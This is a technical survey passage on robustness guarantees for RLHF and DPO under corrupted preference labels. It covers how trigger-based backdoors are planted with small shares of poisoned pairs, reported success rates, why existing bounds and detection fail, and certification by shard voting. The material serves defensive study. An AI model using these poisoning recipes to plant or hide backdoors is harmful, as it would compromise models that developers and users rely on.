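The share q measures how often the trigger appears in the data's prompts, but someone who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt they send. This raises the average loss on their prompts from 0.0002 to 2.

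The form of pessimism given earlier does not prevent this, because it applies the least favourable reward to a policy's average over all prompts. Suppose one feature separates good from bad responses on ordinary prompts, and another does so on triggered prompts, which make up 0.1% of the data. On triggered prompts, the harmful response is worth 1 less than the reference response, but false labels have made it look worth 1 more. With a confidence radius of Γ = 0.3, switching to the harmful response raises the estimated average by 0.001 and the penalty for uncertainty by only 0.00015, so the pessimistic policy switches. If the learner evaluated a triggered prompt on its own, the penalty would be 0.3/√0.001, or about 9.5, which would block the harmful response.

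### The objection from parameter error

Some theorems bound the error in the parameters rather than an average error over prompts. If feature differences have length at most 1, a parameter error of 0.1 puts every predicted reward gap within 0.1 of the truth, with or without a trigger. A small enough parameter bound would therefore rule out every backdoor. Yang and colleagues' policy guarantee for Trim-K also holds for each prompt separately.

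Whether the bound can be small depends on how the trigger appears in the features. If the features do not register the trigger, the model treats a triggered prompt like any other, and an attacker cannot change its response to one without changing its response to both. In that case the objection succeeds. But language models can recognise almost any string, so suppose the trigger has a feature of its own, which is zero in every pair without the trigger. (This feature must combine the trigger with some quality of the response, such as harmfulness, because a feature of the prompt alone cancels out of the feature difference.)

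The second moment of this feature is at most q, since its square is at most 1 in a fraction q of the pairs and 0 in the rest. Uniform coverage ξ is a lower bound on the second moment in every direction, so ξ cannot exceed q, and the corruption term α/(γξ) is at least α/(γq). With q = α = 0.001 and B = 1, the corruption term is at least about 5, ignoring constant factors. The parameter error cannot exceed 2 here, so the bound does not rule out any possible error.

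The table compares the bound with the damage an attacker can do by flipping 100 labels in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. On triggered prompts, the harmless response is worth 1 more than the harmful one, and the fit keeps the estimate between −1 and 1.

| Trigger's share of pairs | Pairs with the trigger | Bound before constants | Largest error from 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
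| 1% | 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5.1 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 51 | 2 |

The bound closely matches the actual damage for common features, so a loose proof doesn't explain why it fails for rare ones. If the attacker can falsify the label on every comparison that contains the trigger, no accurate labels are left to correct the estimate.

Zhou and colleagues let the adversary change only labels, so the trigger must already occur in the data. An annotator who also writes prompts can introduce a pattern that no honest pair contains. Then q cannot exceed α, and the bound stays at 5 or more no matter how many honest pairs the developer collects. Yang and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness, because its denominator contains the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance.

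### Backdoors planted through preference data

The theorems permit backdoors, and experiments have produced them with small amounts of poisoned preference data. In an early paper, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models to prefer harmless responses. The table shows how often the models ranked the harmless response first.

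| Poisoned share of pairs | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

All of these models would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. The backdoor was harder to pass on to the policy. After reinforcement learning with PPO, it appeared only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, or 3% if training made two passes or the attack covered a single topic. The experiments assumed that nobody checked the labels and that both training stages used the same prompts.

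*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models with DPO. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, the trigger raised the frequency of the attacker's chosen content by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Behaviour without the trigger usually changed by less than 2%. Larger models were not consistently safer.

One experiment compared training losses on Llama-2-7b under an attack that lowered the quality of triggered responses. The trigger reduced the average quality score by 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, so rDPO gave almost no protection despite its robustness theorem. IPO, which uses a squared loss, did best, with a drop of 22.7 points.

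Newer experiments confirm that poisoned preference data can plant backdoors, but the amount needed varies widely. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3 and Qwen3 models in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. On the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 2% of the DPO pairs made the trigger work on every test prompt, while smaller shares did not. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had no meaningful effect after PPO, which is consistent with earlier evidence that backdoors are hard to get through reinforcement learning.

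Combining two small attacks at different training stages was more effective than using either alone. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning and at most 1% of the DPO pairs brought the attack success rate close to 100%. A bound that takes α from the preference data alone does not account for the poisoned fine-tuning examples.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, repeated the *PoisonBench* attack with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The attack's success rate on three small models ranged from 1% to 49%, depending on the model, the target and the sampling temperature.

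The clearest counter-evidence comes from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which also used 10% poisoned pairs. After DPO, a Pythia model had learned the attacker's preference on 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs and a Qwen model on 99.6%, but on new prompts they produced the attacker's response only to a limited extent. The paper suggests this is because DPO trains the relative preference between two responses and does not directly make the preferred one likely. Testing the learned preferences may therefore overstate the danger, and one model's resistance is weak evidence that another will resist.

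### Does the share of poisoned data matter?

The theory measures an attack by the share of the data it corrupts, but the number of poisoned examples may matter more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

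If preference data behaved the same way, collecting more of it would improve the guarantee without weakening the backdoor. With 250 poisoned pairs, √α is 0.016 in a dataset of a million pairs and 0.0016 in one of 100 million. The parameter bound would not improve, because α and the trigger's share would shrink together.

Whether preference data behave this way is unsettled. Rando and Tramèr found that two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, which suggests the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees.

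### Guarantees for each group of prompts

A guarantee against backdoors has to hold on the triggered prompts themselves. One way to require this is to bound the largest gap over a collection of prompt groups,

max over groups g of [J_g(π†) − J_g(π̂)],

where J_g is the average true reward on prompts in group g.

A guarantee on the average gap also bounds the gap within any group of prompts, but the bound is very weak for small groups. If π† gives the best response to every prompt, the average gap in a group that makes up a fraction q of prompts is at most the overall gap divided by q. To guarantee an average gap below 0.1 on a group that makes up 0.01% of prompts, the overall gap must be below 0.00001. With a corruption term of √α, this requires α to be below one in ten billion.

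Fitting each group separately gives a better result for large groups. If a group makes up a share q of the data, it contains only qn pairs, and an adversary who concentrates on it can corrupt a share α/q of its labels. With α = 0.005, a group with 10% of the data may have 5% false labels. The corruption term rises from √0.005 ≈ 0.07 to √0.05 ≈ 0.22, and the developer needs ten times as much data for the same chance error. In a group with 1% of the data, half the labels may be false, and no method can guarantee the right answer.

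Guarantees on the error within each group suit large, known groups, such as languages or common subjects. They cannot protect a group defined by a secret trigger, even with more uncorrupted data on the known groups, because the developer does not know which prompts belong to the trigger group and the attacker may have supplied all of its labels.

A learner could instead apply pessimism to each prompt separately, which blocked the harmful response in the earlier example. But this also penalizes rare subjects that annotators labeled honestly. With Γ = 0.3 and a feature worth at most 1 unit of reward, the estimated benefit exceeds the penalty 0.3/√q only if q, the share of pairs containing the feature, is above 9%. Honest labels about anything rarer, including most languages and specialist fields, would have no effect on the model.

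### Certificates from partition and voting

The other approach gives up on estimating the reward accurately and counts how many examples an attacker would have to change. Ghitu and Wicker apply it to text generation, including models trained with DPO:

1. Split the dataset into S separate parts, called shards.
2. Train one model on each shard.
3. For each token of the response, let every model vote, and output the token with the most votes.
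4. Compare the vote counts of the two leading tokens, V₁ and V₂.

Each example belongs to one shard, so changing it can affect only one model. In the worst case, that model moves its vote from the leading token to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 2. If

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1,

no change to k examples can alter the token. With 20 models and a vote of 15 to 5, the lead is 10, so the token is safe against 4 changed examples. A unanimous vote is safe against 9.

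This rule has no coverage or curvature factor and requires no assumptions about how annotators choose. It also applies to the specific prompt being answered, so a rare prompt can have as strong a certificate as a common one. The certificate for a whole response is only as strong as the weakest certificate among its tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker trained three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, using 20 shards. The table gives the range across the models under simple voting.

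| Changed pairs | First token cannot change | First token cannot become a given harmful one | Opening tokens that cannot change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% of prompts | 100% | 5.8–6.3 |
| 5 | 45–70% | 96–99% | 1.3–2.1 |
| 9 | 10–46% | 26–55% | 0.3–0.5 |

A run-off between the leading tokens raises the first column to 42–62% for nine changed pairs. For targeted attacks with nine changed pairs, the paper's collective certificate gives figures above 92%. But it bounds how many of 100 prompts an attacker can change with a single budget, so it is again an average over prompts. An attacker who needs only one triggered prompt can use the whole budget on it.

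Nine pairs is far fewer than the 212 used in Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% attack. Certifying against k changes takes at least 2k + 1 shards, so 212 changes would require 425 shards, leaving about 100 pairs per model in their dataset of roughly 42,500. Whatever the dataset's size, protecting against changes to a share α of the examples leaves each model with fewer than 1/(2α) of them, which is fewer than ten at α = 0.05.

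Some tasks can be learned from few examples. In a test on choosing software tools, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples among 500 models, an average of 100 each. The combined system chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to alter the system's choice.

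However, the response time on a single graphics processor rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

Voting also helped against attacks much larger than its certificates cover. When 10% of the pairs were poisoned, the highest attack success rate fell from 49% for a single model to 6% for the 20-model ensemble. The theorem does not explain this, since every shard probably contained poison. One possible reason is that each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned pairs.

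The certificates cover only the preference data. All 20 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could make them all vote for the same bad output. Ghitu and Wicker also list triggered backdoors as an open problem. They measured their certified rates on ordinary test prompts, and on a triggered prompt the poisoned models may already have reduced the vote margin.

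### Obstacles to detection

If a guarantee is impractical, a developer might try to find the backdoor after training. Random testing is unlikely to succeed. If the trigger appears in a fraction q = 0.0001 of ordinary prompts, a developer needs to test about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger, and one bad response among 30,000 would look like an ordinary mistake. If only the attacker uses the trigger, ordinary prompts will never contain it.

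Searching the data for harmful text does not work well either because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, preference data for safety training are supposed to contain harmful prompts and responses. Finding one trigger may not be enough. Fu and colleagues observed that related triggers absent from the training data also produced the planted behaviour.

Later training on clean data can make a backdoor stop showing up in tests, though the evidence is mixed. Sanderson and colleagues found that DPO or PPO on clean data reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning to nearly zero. They regard the backdoor as deactivated rather than removed, because a small amount of poisoned preference data brought it back.

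In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. In a model with 4 billion parameters, one kind of trigger still worked about 92% of the time and a second kind 10%. When the poisoned share was 0.0005%, the second kind worked on 1.4% of prompts. A developer with clean preference data may therefore still release a model with a backdoor.

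Testing suspicious data on its own can also give a false negative. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples that contained no German but were meant to make it answer in German. The trained model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. In a second experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

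The paper explains the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always occurs together with the task, so the planted behaviour could be attributed to either, and regularisation favours the task. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which makes the trigger the better explanation.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and nobody has yet shown the same effect with preference pairs. If the effect does occur there, a smaller α will not always mean a weaker attack. In the German experiment, adding clean data lowered the poisoned share from 100% to about 5%, which would improve every bound that depends on α. But the backdoor went from never working to working on most triggered prompts.

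## How far the guarantees apply to real training pipelines

A guarantee can fail to protect a real system even when no prompt contains a trigger. The bound may exceed the largest possible loss, or the training pipeline may violate an assumption of the proof.

### The RLHF bound in numbers

For pessimistic RLHF with an adversary who changes labels, Zhou and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap by a universal constant times

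(√(dκ†)/γ) · ( √α + √((d + log(1/δ))/n) ),

apart from a regularisation term. This is the version without privacy noise. The theorem does not state the constant, so the figures below set it to 1. If rewards lie between −B and B, no policy can lose more than 2B, and the bound is informative only when it is below that.

At B = 5, the curvature factor 1/γ is about 150. If α = 0.01 and dκ† is at least 1, the corruption term is then at least 15, which exceeds the full reward range of 10. At B = 1, the factor is about 5, but if dκ† = 100, the corruption term is below 2 only when α is below about 0.0015.

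The table's uniform-coverage column uses the other RLHF bound, α/(γξ), with ξ = 0.01, the best possible value for d = 100. The last column gives the number of uncorrupted pairs needed for chance error alone to fall below 2B in the first bound, with d = 100, κ† = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| B | Curvature factor | Reward range | Largest useful α, dκ† = 100 | Largest useful α, uniform coverage | Clean pairs needed |
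|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2 | 0.15% | 0.39% | 67,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 6 | 0.07% | 0.27% | 140,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.07% | 2.3 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 20 | 0.0000008% | 0.0009% | 12 billion |

The last row matters because Zhou and colleagues describe B as typically growing like √d, which is 10 for d = 100. When B is 10, one false label in 100 million pairs is enough to make the first bound uninformative.

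Even these figures are optimistic. Including a factor of 2√3 (about 3.5) from one step of the proof divides the limits on α in the fourth column by 12. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that feature differences have length at most 1, although two feature vectors of length 1 can differ by 2. Allowing differences of up to 2 raises the curvature factor at B = 1 from 5.1 to 9.5. The figures also use d = 100, which is small for a language model. With 4,096 features, a common size for the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, chance error alone requires about 110 million clean pairs at B = 1 and κ† = 1.

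### Ranking methods with vacuous bounds

Even when two bounds both exceed the reward range, the difference between them can be meaningful. With B = 1, dκ† = 100, α = 0.01 and privacy noise at ε = 1, the corruption term is 5.1 if the attack comes before the noise and 11.0 if it comes after. Both values are too large to limit the loss, but the loose steps in the proof inflate them by the same factor. Their ratio of 2.2 comes from the correction for privacy noise, which amplifies the effect of any label changed after the noise is added. The ranking was correct in the GPT2-large experiments, where every method did worse when the noise came first.

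Other rankings by bounds reflect only how well each method has been analysed. The proven rate for rDPO improved from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2) between 2024 and 2025, although the algorithm did not change. The closed-form bound that Yang and colleagues give for Trim-K is never better than the one for plain DPO, yet Trim-K ended much closer to the clean policy when the attacker flipped the pairs with the longest feature differences. A ranking by bounds is trustworthy when a lower bound or a worked example shows the lower-ranked method failing for the same reason that its bound is worse. The three-answer example does this for coverage, since DPO adopted the embellished answer and the pessimistic policy avoided it.

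### Departures that weaken the bound

Violating some assumptions makes a bound larger but does not invalidate it. Under uniform coverage, the proof bounds the parameter error by 2/(γξ) times the length of the average gradient at θ_true. False labels add at most α to that length. Several other violations add to the same gradient, so each increases the bound as much as some share of false labels would. The conversions below follow from this step of the proof and apply to a linear model with feature differences of length at most 1.

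| Departure | Most it adds to the gradient | Example | Equivalent share of false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed flip rate η̂ differs from η | The difference divided by 1 − 2η̂ | 11% assumed, 10% true | 1.3% |
| Reward gaps differ from any linear function of the features by up to m | m/4 | m = 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Choice probabilities differ from Bradley-Terry by up to τ | τ | 2 percentage points | 2% |
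| Training stops while the gradient still has length e | e | e = 0.01 | 1% |

Each example exceeds 0.39%, the largest share of false labels at which the uniform-coverage bound is informative for B = 1. To stay below that limit, a developer whose labels have a true flip rate of 10% must know the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. *PORT* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO that weights individual tokens, cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets are wrong. That range is too wide to give the precision required. The developer knows the rate exactly only when the noise is added for privacy.

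Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, try to do without a known flip rate by learning a weight for each label. Suppose a share q of the noisy labels on a pair favours response A, and labels for A and B have weights g_A and g_B. Weighted DPO then learns the reward gap

log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g_A/g_B).

At a true gap of 1 with 20% of labels flipped, q is 63.9%, and the labels for the better response need 1.54 times the weight of the others. Qu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a learner finds the right weights if it chooses them by its results on a second dataset with clean labels. Their practical method has no such dataset and instead chooses weights that keep the model's preference between two responses the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. A model that prefers the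 wrong response under both wordings also meets this criterion, so the theorem does not cover the method.

Poor coverage also weakens the bound gradually. If κ† rises from 1 to 100, the first bound becomes ten times as large, and the largest useful α becomes 100 times smaller. The developer can lower κ† by choosing a weaker comparison policy, but this also weakens the guarantee.

Preference pairs are often not independent. An annotator who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairs from one ranking. In the worst case, n is the number of rankings rather than pairs, which multiplies the chance error by √36 = 6. The corruption term under strong contamination doesn't change, because the adversary in that model can already corrupt related pairs together. But a Huber guarantee requires bad labels to occur independently, and a single careless or hostile ranking of nine responses violates that assumption.

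### Departures that void it

An underestimate of α voids the guarantee for any method that takes α as an input. Pessimistic RLHF uses α to set the size of the confidence set, and a set that is too small may exclude the true reward. Trim-K needs K to be at least the number of flips. Overestimates only reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues configured the defences for 48,000 flips on data that had none, Trim-K ended at a KL divergence of 0.018 from the clean policy and Soft-Trim-K at 0.007. The uniform-coverage bound does not have this problem because its estimator does not use α.

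**Rewards outside the assumed range** have the same effect, because the learner searches only parameters of length at most B. Raising B restores the guarantee, but once B is large, each extra unit multiplies the curvature factor by nearly e (about 2.7). For some data, no finite B is enough. For example, if a rule always labels the larger model's response as better, and the model that wrote each response can be identified from its features, the clean labels imply an infinite reward gap.

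Results that treat the features as known, including nearly all the bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies, do not apply when the features change during training. Freezing the features restores the assumption, but frozen features can fail to distinguish the two responses in a pair. In the Reddit data that Yang and colleagues used, 35,256 of the 160,000 training pairs (22%) had no feature difference, probably because the encoder read only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and response together. The labels on those pairs therefore had no effect on what the policy learned.

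When **preferences don't come from a reward function**, the suboptimality gap is undefined. For example, if preferences form a cycle in which each answer beats the next 70% of the time, the closest Bradley-Terry fit predicts 50% for every pair and is wrong by 20 percentage points on each. Only guarantees for general preferences are relevant in this case, such as the one for the self-play version of SquareχPO.

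**Inexact optimisation** is harmless for linear models with convex losses, because a small gradient means that the fit is close to the best one. It may be harmful for neural networks. The theorem for SquareχPO covers networks but assumes that the learner finds the best policy in the class, which nobody can check for a language model.

**Missing coverage** voids the guarantee against a comparison policy that uses a direction absent from the data, because κ† is then infinite.

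### Where corruption can enter current pipelines

In several recent open pipelines, no person compares the responses used for preference training. The table lists the pipelines described at the start of the discussion and gives the closest guarantee for each point where false labels could enter.

| Pipeline | What decides the label | Where corruption could enter | Closest guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
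| Olmo 3, Instella-MoE | Which completion came from the better source | The supposedly worse completion is better, or someone tampers with a generating model | Huber contamination for the labels, strong contamination for altered responses |
| Ministral 3 | A reward model that scores new responses during training | The reward model's own labels, or its errors on new responses | Dueling-bandit bounds with a budget of flips |
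| Rufus-Air | A reward model from another project | Labels that the developers never handled | RLHF bounds for the reward fit, none for the PPO step |

Labels that always favour the larger model's response have errors that depend on the prompt. Suppose the larger model solves 90% of maths problems and the smaller one 40%, independently. Exactly one response is correct on 58% of the problems, and the label is wrong on 6.9% of those. On the other 42%, the responses are both correct or both incorrect, so the label gives no information about correctness. Real errors would cluster on the kinds of problem that the smaller model handles well. If the smaller model wins more than half the time on some kind of problem, a model trained on these labels learns the wrong preference there, and no correction that assumes a flip rate below one half can fix it.

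A rule assigns such a label, so an outsider cannot easily flip it, but they could influence a model that writes the responses. That changes both the text and the meaning of the label. Among the RLHF results, only those of Mandal and colleagues and their multi-agent extension cover this kind of corruption, and their bound requires an α of about two in a million even in a favourable case.

In online DPO, a reward model that overvalues one style of answer mislabels the affected pairs every time they occur. The number of false labels C then grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, and the dueling-bandit bounds on average regret no longer tend to zero. Those bounds also assume linear rewards and an update after every label or two.

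No theorem covers the usual combination of a fitted reward model and PPO under corrupted labels. The RLHF guarantees assume either uniform coverage or a policy chosen by its worst-case reward. PPO's KL penalty discourages all departures from the reference policy, whether or not the data support the learned reward there. The penalty may help in practice, but it doesn't give a bound comparable to the chi-squared penalty's. When RLHF is the last training stage, as it was for Rufus-Air, no later stage can correct what the policy learns from a false reward.

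Mixing the learned reward with other rewards reduces the effect of its errors. If the total reward is 80% a program's check of the answer and 20% the learned reward, an error of 1 in the learned reward changes the total by 0.2. This helps on maths and code, where a program can check the answer. On open-ended questions, where no program can, the learned reward may be the only one, and its errors then affect the total in full.

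### Filters and rules of thumb

Data filtering can break the assumptions even when every label is honest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises practitioners with noisy data to drop pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree. Suppose ten honest annotators label each pair and the true reward gap is always 1. The rule drops 26% of the pairs, and these are the ones whose split labels showed how close the preference was. On the remaining pairs, 79% of the labels favour the better response, up from 73% before filtering, so a fit to the individual labels gives a gap of 1.35. If the developer keeps only the majority label for each pair, 99.3% of the remaining labels favour the better response, and the estimated gap is 4.9.

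The guide also suggests discarding pairs whose label contradicts a reward model. This works if the reward model was trained on better data. If it was trained on the same labels, the filter has the same weakness as small-loss selection and may discard honest labels after an attack.

For an unknown noise rate, the guide recommends IPO on the grounds that its squared loss limits the influence of wrong labels. That explanation is mistaken. IPO penalises the squared distance between the log-ratio margin h and a target of 1/(2β), so a wrong label pushes harder the more the model contradicts it, without limit. Under the ordinary DPO loss, that push never exceeds β. The better argument for IPO is that its target is finite. If a share p of labels favours a response, the loss is smallest at

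h = (2p − 1)/(2β).

Suppose p is the probability that annotators prefer the first of two responses, and each label is flipped at random with probability η < 1/2. The flips multiply 2p − 1 by 1 − 2η. This shrinks the reward margin fitted to the labels but keeps its sign, and the margin stays finite even if the labels were unanimous before the flips.

A third suggestion is to move the reference policy towards the current one during training, so that the model can correct itself after learning from noisy data. If the corruption is persistent, this can make the model's errors worse, because the shifts from each round of false labels add up when the reference moves.

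### Robust losses compared on the same models

Independent comparisons give little reason to expect large gains from a different loss on ordinary data. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 variants of DPO on pairs the model had generated for grade-school maths problems. Li ran each variant five times with its published default settings. Plain DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems, cDPO 50.7%, a distributionally robust variant 50.9% and IPO 52.4%. None of the 19 alternatives was significantly better than plain DPO, which Li advises practitioners to use.

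The study is too small to establish that the loss functions are equally good. With a spread of about 2 points between runs, the difference between cDPO and DPO has a standard error of 1.3 points. After correcting for 19 comparisons, cDPO needed a lead of more than 5 points to be significant. A fault in the data loader also gave 12 of the variants identical final losses in all five runs, so the spread does not fully reflect the effect of data order.

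Results from small models may not hold for large ones. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but 2 points above it at 7 billion. The choice of training method mattered more than most changes to the loss function. In separate runs at the smaller size, online reinforcement learning reached 58.0% and DPO reached 49.1%.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task. On two sets of Amazon reviews, IPO and three other alternatives did not consistently beat plain DPO, and some were noticeably worse. Neither study added label noise, so their results show how much a robust loss helps on the data as collected.

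The comparisons with added noise come from papers that propose a competing method. Cho and colleagues, who propose GAPO, trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and measured how often each model's implicit reward ranked test pairs correctly. The table gives the percentages.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DR-DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10%, at random | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
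| 20%, at random | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 30%, at random | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| 40%, at random | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| 10%, favouring short answers | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20%, favouring short answers | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30%, favouring short answers | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40%, favouring short answers | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

DR-DPO beats DPO at every random flip rate, but it also leads by 2.9 points with no added flips. Its lead is 3.1 points at 10% flips and 1.3 points at 20%, so these results provide no evidence that the advantage comes from handling noise. When the flips favour short answers, DPO beats DR-DPO from 20% onwards, and at 40% GAPO only ties with DPO.

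In other tests of random flips, the benefit of robust methods depended on the noise rate. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model's predictions as the true preferences and flipped training labels at different rates. Its distributionally robust variants did slightly worse than plain DPO and DR-DPO at low noise, but better than both at high noise. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that with 20% of labels randomly flipped, plain DPO lost 8.7% of its performance on AlpacaEval 2, while three methods that treat tokens individually lost between 2.9% and 5.4%.

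In theory, correcting for random label noise helps little when the noise is low. If the true reward gap between two responses is 1 and 10% of labels are flipped, plain DPO learns a gap of 0.78. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two responses equally often, the policy gives the better response more than 99.9% of the time, with or without a correction. Larger gains must come from other effects, such as less memorisation of individual labels.

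Wang and colleagues found that rDPO beat DPO by a large margin when 20% of labels were flipped at random, a plausible rate, and each method used its best setting. Their tests of losses with an explicit flip rate are the strongest evidence that a robust loss can beat tuned DPO, but they were also proposing such a loss. None of the independent studies discussed here repeats the test with added noise.

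Most of these experiments flip labels at random or by a simple rule. Yang and colleagues tested both random flips and flips chosen by an attacker. Of the methods they compared, rDPO performed best under random flips but worst under the targeted attack.
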